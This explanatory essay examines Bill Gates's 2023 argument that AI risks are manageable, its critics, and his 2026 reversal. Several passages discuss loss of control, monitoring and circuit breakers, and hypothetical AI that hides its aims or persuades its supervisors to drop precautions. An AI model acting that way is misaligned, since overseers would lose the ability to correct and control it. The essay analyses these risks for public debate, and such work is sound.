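# Bill Gates's "The risks of AI are real but manageable" (2023): the argument, its critics and his later change of mind

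## What Gates wrote in July 2023

Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder and philanthropist, published the essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable* on his blog on 11 July 2023. In it he considers five harms that people feared from artificial intelligence (AI) and argues that societies can keep them in check, chiefly because they have done so with the harms of earlier technologies. He has since turned against this argument from history. In an August 2026 essay, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he calls analogies with past innovations misleading.

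### The setting in 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research* (Bove, 2023) traces the race between Microsoft and Google for the chatbot market to ChatGPT's release.

Gates had seen the technology earlier than most people. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay he published on 21 March 2023, he recalls meeting the OpenAI team regularly from 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged them to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test, without specific training on its questions. He expected this to take two or three years. That September he watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert gave its whole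 exam the top mark. He decided this was the most important advance in computing since the graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons he first saw in 1980.

He also had money at stake. Microsoft, in which he still owned shares, was one of OpenAI's biggest investors, as TIME pointed out on the day the July essay appeared. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, puts the company's investment at $13 billion. Gates praises OpenAI's research in the essay but does not mention the investment. This does not make his reasoning wrong, but the proposal he opposed would have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful successor to GPT-4, its newest model at the time.

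That proposal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, the day after Gates's first essay. It eventually had more than 31,000 signatories, including Elon Musk. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The halt was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the halt, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. In this debate, a pause means a deliberate, temporary halt to developing more capable AI. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

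Gates rejected the idea within two weeks. According to *‘It won’t solve the challenges’* (Pringle, 2023), he told Reuters that he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should. Bove reports that in May he made the point more sharply to ABC, saying that if the "good guys" pause and others do not, the good guys are probably hurting themselves.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gates signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By July, he had publicly opposed a pause and endorsed the view that AI might threaten human survival.

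### The argument from history

Gates opens the July essay by asking what happens to people who lose their jobs to a machine, whether AI could affect an election, and what happens if a future AI decides that it no longer needs humans. He calls these fair questions and answers that people have controlled the threats from major innovations before. His main example is the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and people responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws instead of a ban. He compares AI in 2023 to the car before speed limits and seat belts.

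Gates reasons from past cases: new technologies have brought serious dangers, but societies got through the turbulence and came out better off, so they can probably do it again. He does not claim certainty. He writes that no one has all the answers, that there are "more reasons than not" to be optimistic, and that people need to move fast. Still, he relies mostly on the past cases, and in his last sentence he names them as the best reason to believe that the risks are manageable.

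Gates had already compared AI to nuclear weapons and nuclear energy in March 2019, at the opening of a Stanford University institute for AI. He described these technologies as both promising and dangerous, and judged the nuclear record "so far so good", according to The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling*.

Gates also argues repeatedly in the July essay that AI can help manage many of the problems it causes, and that legislators will have to adapt old laws and pass new ones, much as they had to tailor fraud laws to the online world.

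The phrase "we've done it before" covers different actions by different groups. Legislators made the rules of the road. Email users learned on their own, often after losing money, to distrust strangers offering fortunes. Teachers changed their lessons when calculators arrived, and governments set up treaties and inspections for nuclear weapons. Whether any of these precedents is a good guide to AI depends on which one Gates has in mind for a given risk, so it helps to consider each risk separately.

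### The five risks

**Deepfakes and elections.** A deepfake is fake audio, images or video made with AI to look or sound like a real person or event. In Gates's first example, a parent gets a voice message that sounds like their child, saying that kidnappers want $1,000 within ten minutes. In his second, a fake video of a candidate robbing a bank spreads on the morning of an election, and journalists and the campaign need several hours to prove it false. By then some people have voted, which could change the result of a close race.

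Gates compares deepfakes to the email scam in which a supposed Nigerian prince promises a large payoff in return for a credit card number. Most people eventually learned to look twice at such messages, and he expects them to "build the same muscle" for deepfakes. He also expects software to help detect fakes. Intel had built a detector, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was working on another. He expects a long contest in which forgers find ways around each detector and its makers respond, with neither side winning for good. He says that nobody has solved the problem and calls himself "guardedly optimistic". The email comparison is weakest for his hardest case, the election example, because voters would have only a morning to grow wary, while email users had years.

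**Attacks on people and governments.** Hackers look for flaws in software by trial and error, which is slow. Security teams search the same way so they can fix the flaws first. Gates expects AI to speed up the search by helping hackers write better code. He also expects phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, to become more convincing because attackers can use AI to draw on public facts about a target's job and friends.

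If criminals and defenders are searching for the same flaws, the side with better tools will tend to find them first, so Gates wants governments and companies to have the newest AI before criminals do. He also argues against a pause in AI development, writing that cybercriminals will not stop making new tools, so the people trying to stop them must not stop either.

The argument is reasonable against a pause that binds only the law-abiding, and Gates was not alone in making it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google, also declined to sign the letter because he thought Chinese developers would carry on. Bove quotes him as saying, "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it." The argument is weaker against what the signatories requested. Gates describes the proposal as keeping people from "implementing new developments in AI", but the letter covered only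 the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Security teams could have kept using GPT-4 and less powerful systems. The signatories also wanted the pause to include all the key developers, so the real disagreement was over whether anyone could achieve that.

Gates also treats governments as potential attackers. He argues that each wants the strongest cyber weapons to deter the others, and that the resulting arms race would leave everyone worse off. He credits the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the treaties and inspections meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, with preventing the all-out war that his generation feared. He suggests that governments consider a similar global body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked organisation that inspects nuclear sites. He proposes it to address cyber weapons, not AI that escapes human control,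 although people often use the IAEA comparison for the latter.

**Jobs.** Gates expected AI to mostly help people work faster over the next few years, in factories as well as offices, and later to write their emails and build their presentations. He thought its effect would be at least as large as the personal computer's but smaller than the Industrial Revolution's. He noted that word processors had changed office work permanently without abolishing it, and that employers and employees had adapted. He believed that demand for teachers, nurses and carers for the elderly would never disappear.

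Gates says some workers will need support and retraining, and he gives that job to governments and businesses. He wants them to avoid a repeat of what happened to Americans as manufacturing jobs declined. Unlike his first precedent, this was a change that societies handled badly, within the lifetime of most of his readers. He does not explain why governments that failed those workers would do better with workers displaced by AI.

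Language models can produce false statements that sound confident, which researchers call hallucination. Gates gives the example of a model that is asked to plan a trip to Tanzania and might suggest a hotel that does not exist. Models can also repeat prejudices from their training text, such as the assumption that doctors are men. Gates attributes both faults to the fact that models produce words that often occur together, without understanding the context of a question.

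Bias and hallucination make up the only one of the five risks for which Gates offers no historical precedent. The closest he comes is a comparison with a person who knows they tend to picture doctors as men and consciously corrects for it. He hopes that developers, especially if they come from varied backgrounds, can build a similar awareness into AI, along with human values. Some researchers thought hallucination was inherent in the technology, but Gates disagrees and points to promising work at OpenAI. On bias, he names the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In March, he had predicted that within two years developers would largely stop AI from inventing hotels and getting mathematics wrong. In July, he gives no date and tells users to check both AI's output and their own biases.

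**Students' writing.** If AI can produce a respectable first draft, students may hand it in as their own and never learn to write. Gates compares this to the spread of electronic calculators in the 1970s and 1980s, when some mathematics teachers feared that students would not learn basic arithmetic, while others used calculators to focus on the thinking behind it. He mentions software that can tell machine-written text from human writing, but he is more interested in teachers who use AI in their lessons. One of them, Cherie Shields, had described in *Education Week* how her students used ChatGPT for outlines and for feedback on their work. Teachers could also use AI's hallucinations in a lesson by having students check the facts in an article it had written.

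He warns that education software mostly serves already motivated students, so it could widen the gap between strong and weak pupils. He also lists computers in the classroom among the experiences to learn from. Four months earlier, Gates had conceded that computers had not meaningfully improved any measure of students' achievement. The example therefore shows that schools can adopt a new technology without disaster, but it provides very little evidence about whether pupils benefit.

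### What he mentions in passing or sets aside

Gates mentions bioterrorism in only half a sentence of his case against a pause, writing that people who want to use AI to design nuclear weapons and bioterror attacks will not stop working either. He gives it no section, precedent or remedy of its own, beyond a general request near the end that companies keep their technology away from criminals and terrorists. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he considered an AI-designed biological weapon a greater danger than a natural pandemic.

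TIME also noted that Gates discusses bias in what AI produces but not the working conditions of the people who help build it, such as outsourced workers in Kenya who were paid less than $2 an hour on OpenAI contracts. It added that he leaves out the copyright lawsuits that writers had begun to bring against AI companies.

The essay's largest omission is AI that can learn any subject or task, which Gates deliberately excludes by limiting himself to risks that "are already present or soon will be". He does raise questions about the more advanced stage of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, which he calls "super AI". He asks what happens if it sets its own goals, what happens if those goals conflict with humanity's, and whether anyone should build it at all. These questions are about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that their makers did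 not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Gates leaves the questions unanswered, saying that thought about longer-term risks should not come at the expense of more immediate ones.

It is unclear whether Gates's argument from history covers superintelligence. In his opening paragraph, he lists AI that wants to be rid of humans as one of three worries and says there is good reason to think "we can deal with them". A few paragraphs later, he sets that worry aside. None of his precedents involves a technology with its own aims. On a fair reading, the essay argues that people can manage five near-term risks and makes no argument either way about superintelligence.

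His timescale does not justify the exclusion either. Gates writes that AI able to learn any task might arrive "in a decade or a century", so it could come as early as 2033. He had given his reason for calm in March, when he wrote that the recent breakthroughs had not brought such AI substantially closer, since existing systems could neither control the physical world nor set their own goals. He concluded then that loss of control was no more urgent than it had been a few months before.

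He had sounded more worried eight years earlier. In a public question session on Reddit in January 2015, he placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" (full answer in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*). He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which should be positive if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He did not understand why some people were not concerned. That spring, in a conversation with Musk, he asked of those who dismissed the danger, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" (Tegmark 2015, *Gates & Musk discuss AI*). Oddly, his tone was calmer in 2023, even though the earliest date in his range was sooner than anything he had suggested in 2015. His signature on the extinction statement suggests that he still took the danger seriously and had chosen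 to write about something else.

### What he asks for

Gates wants governments to build expertise in AI first, so that they can write informed laws on deepfakes, security, jobs and education. His one concrete example is a law that makes clear which uses of deepfakes are legal and how their makers must label them. He says political leaders should be able to discuss AI thoughtfully with voters and must decide how much to work with other countries. His IAEA proposal would need international cooperation, but he leaves the extent of that cooperation for them to decide.

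He asks AI companies to work safely and responsibly by protecting privacy, reducing bias, building in basic human values, spreading the benefits widely and keeping criminals from using the technology. He says customers should always know when they are dealing with an AI, and employers in other industries should help their staff adapt to AI.

The signatories of the pause letter had asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm. Gates proposes none of these, although he praises the licences and safety standards that were introduced for cars.

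Gates asks citizens only to follow developments in AI as closely as they can, because he thinks a healthy public debate will depend on people who understand the technology, its benefits and its risks.

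## The case that history shows AI can be governed

### The argument step by step

Gates does not set out his argument from history formally in the 2023 essay. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Earlier technologies, such as cars and the internet, brought serious new harms.
2. Societies controlled those harms without banning the technologies.
3. AI's harms are like the earlier ones in the ways that matter for control.
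4. Societies can therefore probably control AI's harms too.

Few people would dispute that earlier technologies did serious harm, but whether societies controlled that harm depends on what "control" means. People still die in cars and lose money to online fraud, so Gates must mean that the harm fell to a level most people accept in return for the benefits.

The similarity between AI and earlier technologies is harder to establish, and Gates argues for it mainly by example, comparing deepfakes to email scams and chatbots to calculators. His two general reasons for confidence, that AI can help against its own harms and that legislators can adapt old laws, are sound but limited. A criminal who clones a child's voice to demand a ransom commits a crime much older than AI, and the law may need only small changes to cover the new method. But defenders must get the AI tools in time, and the police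 must be able to find the criminal.

### Cars

Cars are Gates's main example, and official US figures cover almost their whole history. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) lists 36 road deaths in 1900, when the country had 8,000 registered vehicles.

The first rules for drivers came quickly. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit in 1901, and New York outlawed drunk driving in 1910. Congress did not regulate the safety of cars themselves until 1966, when one law let the federal government set standards for new vehicles and another made states run road safety programmes. Carmakers had to fit seat belts in new cars from 1968, but no state made adults wear them until New York did in 1984.

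| Year | Event | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | First statewide speed limit | 54 | 31.76 |
| 1909 | Highest death rate on record | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | First estimate of miles driven | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1961 | Lowest rate before the federal laws | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | Federal safety laws | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1984 | First law requiring adults to wear belts | 44,377 | 2.58 |
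| 2024 | Latest figures | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The rates before 1923 are rough because nobody estimated the miles Americans drove until that year, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. Since 1923, the death rate per mile has fallen by 94%. Americans drove about three and a half times as far in 2024 as in 1966, but fewer people died in crashes. At the 1966 rate, about 181,000 people would have died in 2024 instead of 39,254. This strongly supports Gates's claim that a society can make a dangerous technology much safer without banning it.

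The law's share of the credit is less clear. *Highway safety 1979*, a report under one of the 1966 acts, credits federal standards and programmes with cutting the death rate by 39% since 1966. The FHWA figures show a drop of the same size. However, the rate had already fallen by about three quarters between 1923 and 1966, when there were no federal standards for cars. Better roads, better medical care and more experienced drivers probably all helped, and would have kept helping after 1966. But the rate rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, so the improvement had stopped before Congress acted.

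The same record weakens the argument. About 1.49 million people died on American roads from 1900 to 1965, before the federal government set any safety standards for cars. Gates mentions speed limits and seat belts together, but the federal requirement for belts came 67 years after Connecticut's speed limit.

Measuring deaths per mile also makes the improvement look larger, because people now drive more. The death rate per mile fell by 64% between 1975 and 2024, but the rate per person fell by only 44%, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) by the IIHS, which insurers fund. Progress can also reverse, and the National Safety Council found that deaths per mile rose by 15% from 2019 to 2023. Americans took most of a century to reduce the harm from cars to a level they tolerate, which is still about 39,000 deaths a year.

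### Nuclear weapons

Gates's other large precedent, the system of nuclear controls behind his IAEA proposal, doesn't fit his argument well. Governments let cars spread and then made them safer, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bans all but five of its member countries from ever acquiring nuclear weapons.

The countries that make this promise also accept inspections by the IAEA, which checks that they have not diverted nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Inspectors compare each country's records with what they count, weigh and sample on site. They also seal containers, leave cameras running between visits, and collect surface dust that can reveal how highly a plant has enriched its uranium.

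Inspection is possible because every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Reaching that level usually takes thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from the used fuel. Both routes involve specialised equipment and leave physical traces, so inspectors know what to look for.

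Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and let the IAEA verify that it had done so.

There have also been serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the IAEA discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then asked for wider access, which many countries have granted, but it cannot force the others to agree. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

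Gates gives this regime too much credit for preventing all-out nuclear war. Such a war would have been between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the treaty allowed both to keep their weapons. Fear of retaliation, agreements between the two governments and some luck probably mattered more. The regime more plausibly helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries low.

Advanced computer chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Very few companies can make the best ones, and developers need many thousands of them to train the largest models. The data centres that house these chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could plausibly visit these sites and count the chips.

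But inspectors would learn less from a chip than from a sample of uranium. Dust from a centrifuge plant can show that someone has made weapons material, while a chip looks the same whether its owner used it to train a dangerous model or to recommend films. A finished model is also a file that anyone who has it can copy. Controls on chips could therefore help governments limit who trains the next powerful model, but they would do little about models already in circulation. Gates suggested his agency for cyber weapons, which are among the hardest things to inspect because they also consist of code.

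Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the nuclear approach would work for AI. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that nuclear controls were enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Researchers everywhere know the core techniques. Developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which are at most a few months behind the best closed models. Controls might delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months, but a cheaper way to train models could make the controls ineffective at once.

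### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless share Gates's confidence that societies can manage AI, and they give better reasons for it. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will spread slowly and that, even if its effects are large, people can govern it like earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They say AI mostly does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. If so, people have many chances to intervene between the invention and the harm. This would explain why AI resembles earlier technologies, as Gates's comparisons suggest.

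They expect slow adoption because companies first have to turn a new capability into a product, and then people have to learn to use it and organisations have to change the way they work. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming as an example. A language model is a capability, a code editor built on it is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters.

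Electricity took decades to go through these stages. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Danger slows adoption further. The program AlphaZero mastered a game in just a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn from unlimited crashes. Regulators already supervise medical devices, whether or not they contain AI.

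Kapoor and Narayanan also think people exaggerate how quickly AI has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were choosing its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released the first one.

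Those figures are now more than a year old. Faster progress in AI would not by itself undermine their argument, because they expect AI to keep improving rapidly while its effects lag behind. Faster adoption would weaken it more. If people began handing consequential work to AI so quickly that regulators could not keep up, the comparison with electricity would be much less convincing. They name the adoption rate of new applications as a key indicator to watch.

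### Control and superintelligence

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they do not think this has to lead to loss of control. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that a capable enough AI will gain power, so they focus on alignment, the effort to make AI act as its developers and users intend. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather stop AI from gaining power.

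Engineers already have many ways to control AI systems. They can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor it, make its actions reversible and add circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit. Stock markets got new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to adopt such controls partly out of self-interest, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and led the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that things went worse with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act. They note that transport has had over a century to develop safety standards, and that in the early decades people did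 not hold carmakers responsible for safety.

Their confidence also depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people assisted by AI. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters because an AI that could talk its supervisors out of their precautions would be much harder to control.

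Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The astronomers had to keep watching to find out, so the comparison does not justify ignoring the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the defences they want against misuse would help against misaligned AI.

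The AI as Normal Technology guide says that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". It argues that AI that improves its own design probably would not change this, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. But it concedes that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve its own design.

### Resilience instead of restriction

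Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who can use AI without waiting for institutions such as hospitals or banks to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view of AI's effect on jobs but thought its unforeseen dangers might justify "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

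They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so developers who try to block phishing will often block marketing too. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders to help prevent biological attacks, whether or not the attacker used AI.

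Kapoor and Narayanan find support for this in the history of computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies improved their software and paid people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to the internet. Automated tools that anyone could download have outperformed humans at finding flaws for years. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. By contrast, the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but it had to back down, and encryption later made online banking possible.

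This is the best evidence for Gates's claim that people can use a technology to defend against the threats it creates. The transition was rough, though, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they do not oppose every restriction. They think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they describe US export controls on chips as a modest measure.

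The main weakness of Kapoor and Narayanan's plan is that it relies on governments to do a lot of ordinary work well. Officials would have to fund defences for thousands of institutions, coordinate many agencies and build early-warning systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record at this and has so far done little. The history of car safety is not encouraging either. By August 2026, Gates himself thought AI was advancing faster than governments and society were preparing for it, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

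## The case that history is a poor guide to AI

### The first responses

Few critics answered the July 2023 essay directly. Most of the coverage summarised it, sometimes inaccurately. Fortune (2023), for example, wrote that Gates was dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity, when he had only set them aside.

Henshall (2023) gave a more careful account in the TIME article *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, which pointed out Gates's stake in Microsoft and his silence on low-paid data workers and copyright. Those omissions leave gaps in his list of harms but do little to weaken his argument from history, since bad working conditions and copyright disputes both have long histories. Henshall came closer to addressing that argument when he observed that Gates thought much as AI developers did in preferring further development to a pause. OpenAI had just announced a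 team that would use AI to help control systems much smarter than humans, and Gates also expected AI to supply many of the remedies for its own harms.

The Street, a financial news site, contrasted the essay with earlier remarks by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Kevin Baragona, the founder of DeepAI. Both thought AI would affect work differently from past waves of technology. Gates came to hold much the same view three years after publishing the essay.

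Critics also objected when Gates later played down AI disinformation by saying that people can already type falsehoods into a word processor. The Decoder replied that AI can produce disinformation much faster and on a much larger scale, and perhaps make it more persuasive than a human could. PC Gamer added that people often keep a belief after they learn that the evidence for it was fake. This also weakens his 2023 comparison with email scams, because a voter who learns that a video was fake may still think worse of the candidate, whereas someone who sees through a scam stops believing its story.

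### Mistakes that people cannot undo

People made cars safer largely by learning from crashes. Each crash killed a few people at most, and others could then work out what had gone wrong and change the car, the road or the law. This approach depends on people being able to respond after each failure, so it fails if a single error can kill everyone or leave them unable to correct it.

Most of the five risks in the 2023 essay pass this test. A school that handles chatbots badly can change its rules the following year, and a company can rebuild its computer systems after an attack. A deepfake that swings an election does more lasting damage, but voters can usually choose again at the next one. An engineered virus, which Gates barely mentioned, is a much harder case, because nobody can recall it after release and the first mistake might kill millions of people.

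Loss of control fails the test by definition, so the objection is strongest against the risk that Gates excluded. His claim about the five near-term risks mostly holds up, but the reassurance in his opening paragraph does not, because it also covers AI that wants to get rid of humans.

A defender of Gates could reply that small failures will probably come before large ones. If weaker AI systems misbehave in ways people can notice and study, developers can learn from them as engineers learned from crashes. This hope is reasonable, but it requires the lessons from weak systems to still apply to much stronger ones, which might hide their aims. Developers would also have to slow down when they see a warning.

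Governments have also sometimes tried to prevent a disaster before it happened. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, without waiting for a nuclear war. But this precedent supports restricting a technology in advance, which is closer to what the pause letter's signatories wanted than to what Gates wanted in 2023.

### What survival proves

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers another reason to distrust the historical record as a guide. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that bring both benefit and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball because it has been lucky, not because it has been careful.

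His main example is nuclear weapons. Before doing the research, physicists could not have known that a bomb would need materials as scarce as enriched uranium and plutonium. If anyone could have made one from common materials, he argues, civilisation might not have survived the discovery. The nuclear inspections that Gates praised rely on this scarcity, which nobody designed. Bostrom's argument shows that success with earlier balls is little evidence about the next one, though it does not show that AI is a black ball.

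Survivorship bias further weakens the historical record as evidence. Whether the chance that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity between 1945 and today was 1% or 50%, anyone looking back now would find that it did not happen, because otherwise nobody would be here to look. The record therefore cannot help to decide which probability is right.

Some would answer, fairly, that a person is more likely to be alive in the safer world. But the chance of survival is 99% in that world and 50% in the other, so being alive favours the safer hypothesis by only about two to one. Whether or not one accepts this argument, Gates's 2019 verdict on nuclear technology, "so far so good", is weak evidence that the danger was small.

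This problem affects only catastrophes that would leave no one to record them. Many people survived to count road deaths, so the fall in the death rate is strong evidence. People would also have survived to record a technology that killed a tenth of humanity, and no technology has killed that many. The historical record is therefore most useful for the harms that Gates discussed at length and least useful for extinction, the danger named in the statement he signed in May 2023.

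### The dispute over "AI as normal technology"

Such a sudden catastrophe would be unlikely if AI is a normal technology, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, because they expect its effects to come gradually as people adopt it. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, disagreed in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that AI was already spreading quickly, and that professionals were using chatbots in serious work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

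They were more worried about AI that does AI research. If AI can speed up its own development, the most important changes could happen inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has adopted much AI. Regulators might then have to deal with a very capable system after having little experience with weaker ones. The writers also doubted that people could safely control a system smarter than themselves without aligning it first.

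Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a more intelligent model would still need people to give it access, money and authority. This is a good answer if people remain cautious about what they hand over, but it is less reassuring if competition pushes companies to hand over more than they can supervise.

The two groups then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) together. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon. Even the best-known defenders of the comparison with earlier technologies therefore accept that the comparison would stop working if AI became that capable soon.

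### Why Gates changed his mind

Gates's tone had begun to change by January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he was still optimistic in his annual letter, but now with caveats, including about bioterrorism and jobs. He now ranked bioterrorism above natural pandemics as a threat. According to Fortune, he also expected AI's effect on employment to grow over the next five years and wanted governments to use 2026 to prepare.

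Gates gave his new view in full on 26 August 2026, in a nearly 6,000-word essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. *High tech leader demands restraints on AI* is a shorter version. In an interview with The New York Times, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said he had decided to speak because AI had improved far more than he expected and the industry had ignored milestones that it once said would call for more caution.

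The improvement he found most shocking was in programming, the subject he knows best. He told the newspaper that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had stunned him in 2026. Only the graphical user interface and OpenAI's 2022 demonstration had stunned him that way before, he said. He said such tools were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

Gates argues that Americans' move from farms to offices is a poor guide to AI, though many people expect workers to find new jobs as they did then. He says that shift took several generations and created jobs that needed human cognition, while AI can substitute for cognition. He expects robots to start competing with people for some work in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. Workers who leave one industry might find that AI has also reached the next.

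Gates (2026), in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, a set of long extracts from the August essay, also describes how competition could speed this up. If one company replaces workers with AI and uses the savings to cut prices, its rivals will feel pressure to do the same, and start-ups will do it if established companies do not. He expects the biggest change when AI can do a job almost without error, because employers will no longer need people to supervise it. In 2023 he had hoped developers would stop AI from inventing facts, but by 2026 he saw that greater reliability would also put more jobs at risk.

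This is a serious objection to the comparison with farm work, but it is a forecast, and Gates himself called it "a hell of a claim". He also concedes that cheaper software will create new demand for software engineers, as long as humans remain better at some of the work, such as design. He and more optimistic economists differ on how much of that work will remain.

**AI spreads quickly.** In *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, Hutchinson (2026) reports Gates's point that personal computers took 20 years to change working life significantly. People had to buy those new machines, whereas much of AI now reaches them on phones and computers they already own.

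Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that getting access to AI is much easier than reorganising a hospital or a bank around it. Gates partly agrees. He told Axios that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly" but that most of the bad was imminent. This is plausible, because criminals have no institution to reorganise first. In 2023 he expected AI to help defenders find software flaws before criminals did, but he now writes that attackers are gaining new capabilities faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses.

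**Gates says the industry is crossing its own warning points.** He told GeekWire that people in AI had long described certain developments as moments to stop and think, such as AI that makes it easier to build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack, machines that people come to depend on emotionally, large job losses, and loss of control. He said the industry was "in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds". He had once thought loss of control was many years away but was no longer sure, partly because he had heard Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, explain that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable.

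In September Gates went further in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. According to *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026), he believed that AI had crossed the biological and cyber thresholds early in the year and that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane". *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near".

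Societies ignored early warnings before AI, as the long wait for federal car safety standards showed. Gates's point about ignored warnings is stronger when he combines it with AI's speed, because societies have usually responded late to the dangers of technology, and a late response to AI may not be good enough.

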